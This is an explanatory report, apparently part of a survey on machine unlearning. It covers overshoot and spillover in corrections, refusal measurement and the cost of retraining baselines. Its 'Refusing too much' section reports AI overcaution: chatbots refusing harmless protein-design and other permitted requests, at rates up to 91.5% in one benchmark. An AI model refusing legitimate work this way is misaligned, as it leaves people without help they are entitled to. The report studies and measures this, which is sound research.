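Gradient ascent raises the loss, −ln p, which has no upper limit. In the example above, the retrained model's loss of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 30% for the right answer. Nothing in the procedure stops it there, and at a loss of 4.0 the probability is down to 1.8%. For a classifier, the updates also get larger along the way, because the update to the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, which rises from 0.70 at a loss of 1.2 to 0.98 at a loss of 4.0. In ordinary training, the same factor shrinks the updates as the model learns the answer.

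Many methods add a second term that keeps the loss low on the retain set. This limits the damage elsewhere, but it doesn't determine how much the model forgets. That depends on the number of training steps and on the learning rate, which sets their size. Luong and Chen ran six corrections for ten epochs at five learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. Across those rates, WGA went from a privacy leakage of −100%, where the model still recognised the forgotten answers, to +54%. NPO, a variant that makes smaller updates as the probability of the forgotten answers falls, went from −100% to +52%. Five of the six corrections reached or passed the retrained model's level within that range of learning rates.

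Yang and Yeung also found that gradient ascent and NPO overshot their retrained reference. Yet at least 77% of the models from each method failed the screen for leftover knowledge. So a correction can apparently overshoot on the trained sentences and still leave the fact recoverable through different wording.

One remedy is to choose the stopping point after the run ends. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes a "rewind" for SCRUB, which pushes a model away from its old answers. The developer sets aside examples that resemble the forget set but were not used in training, runs SCRUB to the end, and measures the final model's error on them. The developer then restores the saved version of the model whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. Rewinding made membership inference much harder.

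A single stopping point can be right only on average. Hayes and colleagues observed that models unlearn some examples faster than others, so by the time a model has unlearned the slow ones, it may have overshot on the fast ones. A simple method they tried for choosing a separate stopping point for each example did not improve privacy.

Luong and Chen propose giving the correction a target instead. Their method, SHIFT, moves a fine-tuned model's weights halfway back to their values before fine-tuning, then trains briefly on the retain set. This training restores what the model can learn from the retain set, so the remaining change should reflect what it had learned only from the forget set. SHIFT extrapolates from that change to estimate the retrained model's predictions, trains the original model towards them, and repeats the process. Luong and Chen prove that, under a linear approximation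 of fine-tuning, the process stops changing the model once it reaches the retrained one.

At the three highest learning rates on TOFU, SHIFT's privacy leakage stayed between −23% and +6%. It did less well on MUSE's news articles. On questions about the removed articles, it scored 0.572, compared with 0.328 for the retrained model and 0.644 for the untouched one, so it had removed less than a quarter of the knowledge it should have. SHIFT also requires the weights from before fine-tuning, so it can't be used to remove anything a model learned in its original training.

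### Spillover

Spillover tends to happen because a model uses the same internal features for several purposes. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer et al., 2024) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to recognise horses by the striped hurdles in the background. Suppressing the hurdle feature may also weaken the feature for stripes, which the classifier needs to tell zebras from horses.

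Their main experiment used ISIC2019, a set of skin photographs for diagnosing cancer. Some contain band-aids, pen marks or reflections of a lamp, and these happen to go with particular diagnoses, so classifiers learn to rely on them. The correction estimates the direction v in which such an artefact shifts the network's internal activations a, then removes the shift:

corrected activations = a − v · (v · (a − z))

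Here v has length one and z is the average activation for images without the artefact. The formula would do no harm if artefact-free images did not vary along v, but they did. For example, pale skin and white patches produced activations much like those of a reflection.

Bareeva and colleagues compared applying the formula to every image with applying it only under certain conditions. In the version shown here, the conditions were that the classifier predicted a diagnosis linked to the artefact and that a detector found the artefact in the image. The table gives accuracy on images without artefacts and on images to which they added a reflection.

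| Network | Images | Untouched | Always corrected | Corrected under both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | No artefact | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet18 | Added reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | No artefact | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| VGG16 | Added reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | No artefact | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Added reflection | 57.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

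The untouched model is a fair reference for images without artefacts, since they contain nothing to correct. Correcting every image lowered scores on these images by 16 to 34 points compared with that model. Judging by its other scores, EfficientNet-B0 seems to have given every image the same diagnosis after correction. Applying the correction only when the conditions were met prevented nearly all of the drop in scores.

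The conditions also removed much of the correction's benefit. With ResNet18, accuracy on images with a reflection barely changed. With VGG16 it rose by only seven points, compared with 37 when the correction was always on, because the conditions do not always trigger when they should. A correction that is seldom applied will rarely do harm, so low spillover counts in its favour only if there is also evidence that it worked. Requiring only the diagnosis did better on ResNet18, with 83.3% accuracy on images without artefacts and 59.5% on those with a reflection.

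*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) argues that removing a class from a classifier mainly harms predictions on retained images that resemble that class, and that an average over the whole retain set can hide this harm. It proposes testing the model on slightly altered versions of the forgotten images and comparing its predictions with adjusted predictions from the original model. The adjustment removes the forgotten class and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 100%. If the original model gives an image 60% for "cat", 30% for "dog" and 10% for "fox", a model that has properly forgotten cats should give 75% for "dog" and 25% for "fox".

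In language models, overshoot and spillover can occur together. In Luong and Chen's test, WGA reduced word-for-word recall of the removed news articles to 0.079, well below the retrained model's 0.202. It also reduced the score on questions about the articles that should have been kept to 0.228, compared with 0.560 after retraining. NPO left recall of the removed articles too high, at 0.441, and still lowered the score on the kept articles to 0.496.

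Whether an effect on related data counts as spillover again depends on the request. *PrivUn* (2026) reports that correcting a language model for 5% of the private data to be removed, which came from a collection of Enron emails, also suppressed the other 95%. One type of attack recovered less than 1% of either part. This effect is welcome if the developer wants all of that data gone and has found only 5% of it, but it would be spillover if only the people in that 5% had asked for deletion.

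Distance between weights is a poor measure of spillover. *Unlearning for Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that gradient ascent forgets too much, because its weights ended up 69 to 150 units from the retrained model's, while those of most other methods were within about ten. But the gradient ascent model ranked documents about as well as the retrained model, and the method that ranked worst was among those with closer weights. The study used a linear model, in which doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so the weights can be far from the retrained model's without any loss in ranking quality.

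### Refusing too much

Safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the chatbot refuse harmless ones. To measure this, researchers write requests that they judge to be safe and count how many the model refuses. A model retrained without the safety training can't serve as the reference, because it would answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

In *RefusalBench* (May 2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues did this for biology with 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set ask for help with the same kind of protein-design task but for different targets: a human protein with no known security concerns, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" target such as a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. They gave every prompt to 19 models five times and used other language models to judge whether the answers were refusals.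 A separate set of 15 prompts asked for something openly harmful.

They summarise each model by Youden's J, which is its refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Difference (points) | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 100% |
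| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 | 1.3% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.6. It could not have refused more of the dual-use or openly harmful prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused them all. On this set of prompts, the change was almost entirely overcorrection. But it may not have come from the model's training. The test measured the whole service, and on the openly harmful prompts every refusal from Anthropic's models came from a content filter.

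Whether Gemini counts as undercorrected depends on what a good model would refuse. If a good model refuses dual-use prompts, Gemini is badly undercorrected, with a difference of only 13 points, but those prompts describe legitimate research. If a good model refuses only open requests for harm, Gemini is close to ideal, with 96.0% against 3.8%. A baseline of requests judged safe is therefore no more neutral than a filter for hazardous text, because someone has to decide which requests count as safe.

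Refusing more often does not reliably make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights. They refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts, and this rate had almost no correlation with how often they gave harmful answers (r = −0.03). The model that refused 40.70% of harmless prompts still answered 11.70% of toxic prompts harmfully, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% of harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of toxic ones harmfully. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested 72 models giving instructions to a care robot, also found no significant correlation. Those models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions.

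*SSP-Bench* (2026) seems to contradict this, since models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.84). But it measured refusals, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, which a model can avoid without refusing, for example by responding to a hateful prompt with something harmless. Refusal rates also depend on the prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts in one of Al Hasan and Biswas's collections and 2.8% in another, so an over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

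### Going past the reference on purpose

Sometimes a model trained without the unwanted data is still not good enough. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology still answered about 40% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A developer who fears that someone will use a model to make a weapon has no reason to stop at 40% if a correction can go lower. The Streisand effect hardly matters here, because people already know that developers remove such material. The same reasoning applies to a poisoned image. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), SCRUB can aim for the highest possible error on the forget set when the data is biased or poisoned, but for privacy the error should match the retrained model's.

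This argument is good where exposure is the danger, but it changes what the developer has to measure, including whether someone can recover the correct answers by reversing the model's outputs. If a model gets only 10% of yes-or-no questions right, anyone who flips its answers will be right 90% of the time. For such questions, overshooting the reference is safe only down to chance, because a score well below chance reveals the correct answers.

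The developer also has to test whether the removal lasts. Luong and Chen retaught corrected models half of the forgotten TOFU authors and tested them on the other half. RMU's extraction strength, which measures how easily a model completes a memorised answer, rose from 0.029 to 0.195, so its very low score before retraining was a poor guide to how well the removal would hold. *BLUR* (2025) found that even harmless training data partly reversed every correction it tested, and that data closer to the forgotten subject reversed more. A test should therefore include several kinds of retraining data, from unrelated text to text on neighbouring subjects.

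A developer who has given up on matching a reference on the target still needs one to measure spillover. For a weapons-related correction, that means testing the model on ordinary biology close to the removed material, questions that mix permitted and forbidden subjects, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the forget set contains personal material, such as posts by identifiable people, the developer should also check for unusually high losses, even if the weapon was the only concern, because such losses can expose those people through the Streisand effect.

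## The cost of each baseline and the fidelity of cheaper stand-ins

The untouched model costs nothing, and a placebo correction costs about as much as the correction itself. Every other baseline requires training a model again, which is expensive for a large language model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives one of the few public breakdowns of training costs. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour, or about $5.6 million in total. That figure excludes earlier research and test runs, and V3 was known for being cheap to train for its size.

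Producing a feasible retrained model takes one more training run, and the developer must have kept the data and the training recipe. The oracle takes about the same amount of computation, but someone would also have to check every example for errors unless the errors were planted.

The relabelled model adds the cost of annotators. Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce data for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it paid its experts over $85 an hour on average. At that rate, if an expert needed one minute per word to relabel SemCor, the collection of 226,036 words marked with their dictionary senses, one expert's labels would cost about $320,000 and three independent sets nearly $1 million. Checking only the 21% of labels that GPT-5.5 disputed would cut the cost of three sets to about $205,000, but would miss any mistakes that GPT-5.5 shared with the original annotators.

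### Why testing takes more retraining than deployment

Corrections are attractive because a developer can deploy a corrected model without retraining anything. But checking first that the method works requires knowing what retraining would have produced and how much the result varies. In *ERASE*, one correction took minutes while retraining took hours, but the comparison still needed models retrained with five seeds.

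The number of runs grows quickly, because each forget set has its own retrained model:

training runs = seeds × (1 + forget sets)

The 1 is for the original model, which also has to be trained once per seed. Five seeds and three forget sets therefore require 20 runs, which would cost about $112 million at the price of V3.

Some tests need still more models. The membership inference attack in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* used four additional models trained without the forget set. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) used 300 retrained models for each share of the data removed to check a low-compute method of predicting the effects of removing data. This was feasible because the models were small. For large models, a developer usually has to use a stand-in for the retrained model.

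### Retraining only the fine-tuning stage

Fine-tuning after the main training is comparatively cheap. For V3 it took 5,000 GPU-hours, about $10,000, so a developer could repeat that stage 500 times for less than the price of one full run. If the forget set was used only in fine-tuning, repeating that stage without the set gives a proper retrained model.

TOFU is designed so that everything a model learns about its invented authors comes from fine-tuning. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) fine-tuned a language model with over a billion weights on TOFU in 29 minutes on one GPU. Repeating the fine-tuning without 400 of the examples took just as long.

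TOFU keeps the same definition of success, but its task differs from most real ones. The model learns the facts last, in a short, concentrated stage, whereas real personal data is often scattered through the main training text and copied in several places. Corrections can also use weights saved just before fine-tuning, as SHIFT does. A method that works on TOFU may therefore fail on data a model learned early.

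The reference also has to come from the same training recipe. X compared his exactly retrained model with the reference model supplied with TOFU's evaluation software, which came from a different training run. The retrained model clearly failed TOFU's forget quality test, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The untouched model did about as badly, and its scores had almost the same distribution as the retrained model's. X doesn't know how well the model had learned the removed facts in the first place, so we can't conclude much about forgetting from this result. But it does show that a model can fail against a downloaded reference even when it really was retrained without the data.

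Even "the same recipe without these examples" can mean several things. A developer can leave the removed examples' places in the batches empty, make the batches smaller, or fill the gaps with later examples. In X's tests on a small language model, smaller batches and filled gaps each produced final weights that differed from those produced with empty places, although the retained data, starting weights and GPU type were the same.

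### A smaller model or an earlier checkpoint

The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of training tokens. A run with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the tokens takes about a hundredth of the computation, so a developer can retrain many times and measure the noise directly. The developer can train the smaller model on a sample of the same data and test it on the same questions.

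Changes with model size are harder to predict. Smaller networks memorise fewer wrong labels, while SGTM and DETER both worked better in larger models, so a small-scale result could be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on the method. Larger language models also resemble one another more than smaller ones do late in training, so estimates of retraining noise from small models may be too high.

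A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. One saved before the forget set arrived has certainly learned nothing from it and requires only storage, but it has also missed all the good data that came later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checkpoint scores 68% on a general test, the uncorrected model scores 75%, and a properly retrained model would score 74.5%. A corrected model that also scored 74.5% would appear, when compared with the checkpoint, to have kept 6.5 points of ability that it should have lost.

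The remedy is to continue training from the checkpoint on the retained data. X did this using a log of the original run's example order, random seeds and learning rates. The resulting models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, were bit-for-bit identical to models trained in separate runs without the forget set. The log was much smaller than a checkpoint, but a developer has to start keeping it before anyone requests a deletion.

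How much this saves depends on where the data is. If the examples to be removed occupy m random places in a single pass through the data, then even with a checkpoint just before the first of them,

expected share of training to repeat ≈ m / (m + 1)

Retraining from the last checkpoint before the first removed example repeats, on average, half the run for one randomly placed example, 95% for 20 scattered examples and 99.9% for about 1,000. When X removed a block of examples from late in the run, it had to repeat only 41%. An earlier checkpoint is useful for removing a data set that a developer added on a known date, but nearly useless for scattered records.

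### Sharded training

Another way to prepare is to divide the data from the start. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed SISA training, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained the example. Each shard is further divided into slices that are added to training one after another, with a checkpoint saved before each, so retraining can start from the checkpoint just before the slice that contained the example.

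With S shards of equal size and K random deletions handled together, the expected share of models to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, the expected share that needs retraining is 5% after one random deletion, 34% after eight and 95% after 60. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards, though slicing still helps.

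With 20 shards of 50 slices each, processing eight deletions from a data set of purchases was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and processing 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast. Accuracy there, counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five, fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data. Starting from models already trained on other images reduced the drop to about two points.

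SISA retrains a sharded system exactly, but this doesn't show what retraining an ordinary model would have produced. On ImageNet, an ordinary corrected model might score nearly 20 points higher than the sharded one even if it retained no influence from the removed data.

For language models, the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* considers sharding rarely practical because it needs special training pipelines and much more storage. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) points out that every answer also requires running all the models. Using fewer shards means fewer models to train and store, but more retraining for each deletion. *SoK* (2026) says this trade-off limits the approach as models and data sets grow. Later versions shard only adapters, which are small trainable additions to a fixed language model. Adapters take less compute to retrain, but *DP2Unlearning* criticises one such method for generalising poorly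 and using a lot of memory. Retraining an adapter also cannot remove anything that the fixed model learned.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) divides a language model by data owner instead. Each owner trains a part of the network, called an expert, on private data, and the developer combines the experts without training them together. Anyone running the model can then remove an owner's data by leaving out that owner's expert, with no further training. Combining an expert trained on public data with the owners' experts improved results by 41% on average, and the combined model beat a standard one trained on all the data with the same computation. So separating the data doesn't always make the model worse. But this method can only remove a whole data set, and deleting one document would still mean retraining the expert that learned from it.

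### Held-out examples as "never seen"

A developer with held-out examples can use the untouched model's behaviour on them as a target for the examples to be forgotten, without retraining from scratch. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* uses this target in a correction called ReGUn. For each batch of images to forget, ReGUn picks held-out images with the same mix of classes and averages the untouched model's predictions on them. It then trains the model to output that average for the images to forget, while also training on the retain set.

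The published results allow a check of the underlying assumption. The third column below can be calculated without retraining, using only the untouched model and unseen images, and is supposed to estimate the fourth. The forget sets were random samples, and the two networks were image classifiers with 11 million and 28 million weights.

| Data | Share removed | Untouched model's accuracy on unseen images | Retrained model's accuracy on the forget set |
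|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 94.2% | 90.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1% | 61.2% | 61.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 61.0% | 59.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50% | 61.2% | 48.3% |

The stand-in is excellent for small random deletions but misleading for large ones, because a model retrained on half the data is worse at recognising new examples. On Tiny-ImageNet, using it would set the target almost 13 points too high.

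ReGUn uses the untouched model's predictions as targets, although that model has trained on the forget set. To test whether this matters, the study also ran ReGUn with predictions from a retrained model. For random forget sets, the results were about the same. The two models differed on individual held-out images, but averaging over a batch removed about 90% or more of the difference. When the task was to forget a whole class, the retrained model gave better targets, as one would expect, since the untouched model still recognises that class.

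Averaging also discards detail, because ReGUn uses one target for the whole batch, while a retrained model is more confident on some images than on others. The held-out examples also have to resemble the forgotten ones, and on TOFU the unseen facts used to screen for leftover knowledge did not. Mislabelled or unusually difficult examples pose the same problem, since they differ from a random sample by definition.

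ReGUn set aside about 9% of the training images, though a hundredth of that number gave most of the benefit.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what removing an example would do to a model without removing it. Picture the training loss as a bowl, with the trained model at the bottom. Taking out one example tilts the bowl slightly, and the bottom moves. The gradient of the example's loss measures the tilt, and the curvature of the bowl determines how far the bottom moves. With N training examples,

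weights without z ≈ weights + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, and H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvatures in all directions. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the gradient for a test example gives the change in the test loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/N) · g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Suppose a model has one weight, N is 1,000, the curvature is 2, g(z) is 4 and g(test) is 5. Removing z then moves the weight by 0.002 and raises the test loss by 0.01, so z was slightly helpful.

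The formula works well for simple models with a single best solution. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why it often fails for neural networks. They identified five differences between the estimate and retraining from the start:

1. The estimate describes a change from the trained weights, but retraining begins from the initial ones and may reach a different solution.
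2. In practice the formula includes an extra term, called damping, that makes the calculation possible but also holds the weights near their old values.
3. Developers usually stop training before the bottom of the bowl, so some of what happens in retraining is just the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
5. Computers can only approximate H⁻¹ for a large network.

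The last two are calculation errors, and they were small. Most of the mismatch came from the first three, which change what the estimate measures. The estimate closely approximates how the model would change if it moved away from one example while its weights and its other predictions stayed as close as possible to what they are now. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

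In one experiment, researchers removed 20 training examples, one at a time, from networks that read handwritten digits, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Training on from the old weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
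| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty removals give imprecise correlations, but the difference between the columns is too large for that to matter. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) therefore used the PBRF as its target for language models.

The PBRF is reasonable for finding labels that look wrong, but it is biased for evaluating corrections because it is built on the assumption that the other predictions should not change. Vedernikov used almost the same objective for the engagement model, so a correction of that kind would score well against an influence estimate whether or not it resembled retraining.

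Newer methods estimate something much closer to the effect of retraining. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the seed and the order of the data, then works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have altered the final loss on a test example. It predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their individual effects. For random removals of 1% of CIFAR-10, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of actual retraining, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model, the correlation was 0.97. Accuracy declines as more data is removed, because the method makes a linear approximation to a nonlinear response.

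Working backwards requires the model's state at every training step. Saving every state would take too much space, so the algorithm in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) saves a few and recomputes the rest. In practice, the calculation for one test question takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each test question, though each result applies to every small forget set. Retraining is needed only once per forget set, so a developer with one deletion request and 500 test questions would use far less compute by retraining.

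Chen and colleagues' method, SPELL, reduces computation by calculating influence on weighted mixtures of test examples and estimating the separate effects from the results. For 500 test images, the full 500 calculations gave a correlation with retraining of 0.91. SPELL reached 0.45 with 100 calculations and 0.34 with 50. Fifty calculations still take as much compute as at least 150 training runs, so the method saves compute only when someone wants to evaluate a great many possible removals.

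Even an accurate calculation has two limits. First, the tests removed random examples, whereas real forget sets often consist of near-copies. If a phone number appears on two pages, removing either page alone has little effect because the other remains, so the calculation would add two effects close to zero and predict almost no change from removing both. Second, some models help produce their own training data, as in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that two counterfactuals that are otherwise the same differ for these models. For example, one could delete a conversation and keep the later training data unchanged, or delete it and let the model generate new conversations without having learned from it.

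### The baselines side by side

| Baseline | Question it answers | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | Did the correction change anything? | None | Treats every lost ability as damage |
| Placebo correction | Did the choice of target matter? | One correction per placebo | Easy to beat if the target is random |
| Feasible retrained | What would training without the known bad data give? | One full run per seed and forget set | Still learns from undiscovered bad data |
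| Oracle retrained | What would training without any bad data give? | The same, plus a complete list of the bad data | Usually limited to planted errors |
| Relabelled | What would training on right labels give? | The same, plus annotators | Inherits the annotators' mistakes |
| Fine-tuning stage only | What if this stage had left the data out? | Often under 1% of a full run | Data learned late and in one block |
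| Smaller model | What does retraining do at this size? | About 1% at a tenth of the weights and tokens | Effects that change with size |
| Earlier checkpoint | What did the model know before the data arrived? | Storage | Lacks the good data that came later |
| Sharded training | What would this sharded system be without the data? | Part of a run per deletion, and many models to maintain | Often less accurate than one model |
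| Held-out examples | How does the model treat similar data it never saw? | A small share of the data | Wrong for large or unusual forget sets |
| Influence functions | How would the model shift if little else changed? | Gradients and curvature, with no retraining | Favours staying near the untouched model |
| MAGIC | How would this particular run have ended? | 3–5 runs per test example | Misses the combined effect of near-copies |

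### Spending a fixed budget

A developer without the compute for a full retraining can still learn a good deal by first testing the stand-in at a small scale. Suppose a full run takes 100 units of compute and training a small copy of the model takes one.

1. Train the small model with five seeds, and retrain it for two forget sets of the kind expected in practice. By the formula above, this takes 15 runs, or 15 units.
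2. Apply every candidate correction to the small models, along with a placebo. Score the results and the untouched models twice, once against the retrained models and once against the stand-in.
3. Check whether the two sets of scores put the corrections in the same order, and record how far apart the scores are.
4. Apply the best corrections at full scale, score them against the stand-in, and publish the gap found at small scale next to the result.

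For the third step, Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement. If d is the difference between a correction's two ranks and n the number of corrections,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

Suppose a stand-in ranks six corrections in the same order as the full-scale test, except that it swaps the first and second and also the fifth and sixth. Then Σd² is 4 and Spearman's ρ is 0.89. A random order would do at least this well only 1.7% of the time. But the stand-in ranks the wrong correction first, so the developer should check whether the top two differ by more than retraining noise. If they do, both should go on to the full-scale test. Otherwise, the reversal hardly matters.

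The order of corrections and the size of their gap from retraining need separate checks. In Chen and colleagues' results with 50 calculations, their other method, MAGE, reproduced the full table of influences with a relative error of 0.49, compared with 0.84 for SPELL. Yet SPELL was better at predicting which removals would change a given test result most, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.24 for MAGE. A few test images with very large influences dominate the overall error, while the correlation counts every image equally. A developer choosing among corrections needs the right order, but one who has to show that a model is close to a retrained one needs the size of the gap.

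The published result could then look like this, again with invented numbers. At small scale, held-out examples put the target for forget-set accuracy 1.5 points above what the retrained models scored. At full scale, the held-out target is 80% and the corrected model scores 79%. If the gap is the same at both sizes, a retrained model would score about 78.5%, so the corrected model is probably about half a point above it, despite being one point below the stand-in. Repeating the first three steps at a second small size would show whether the gap is growing.

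If the stand-in ranks the corrections incorrectly even at small scale, the developer has no reason to trust it on the full model. The developer can either set aside resources for a single full retraining and roughly estimate the noise from the small runs, or claim only what a comparison with the untouched model and a placebo can support.
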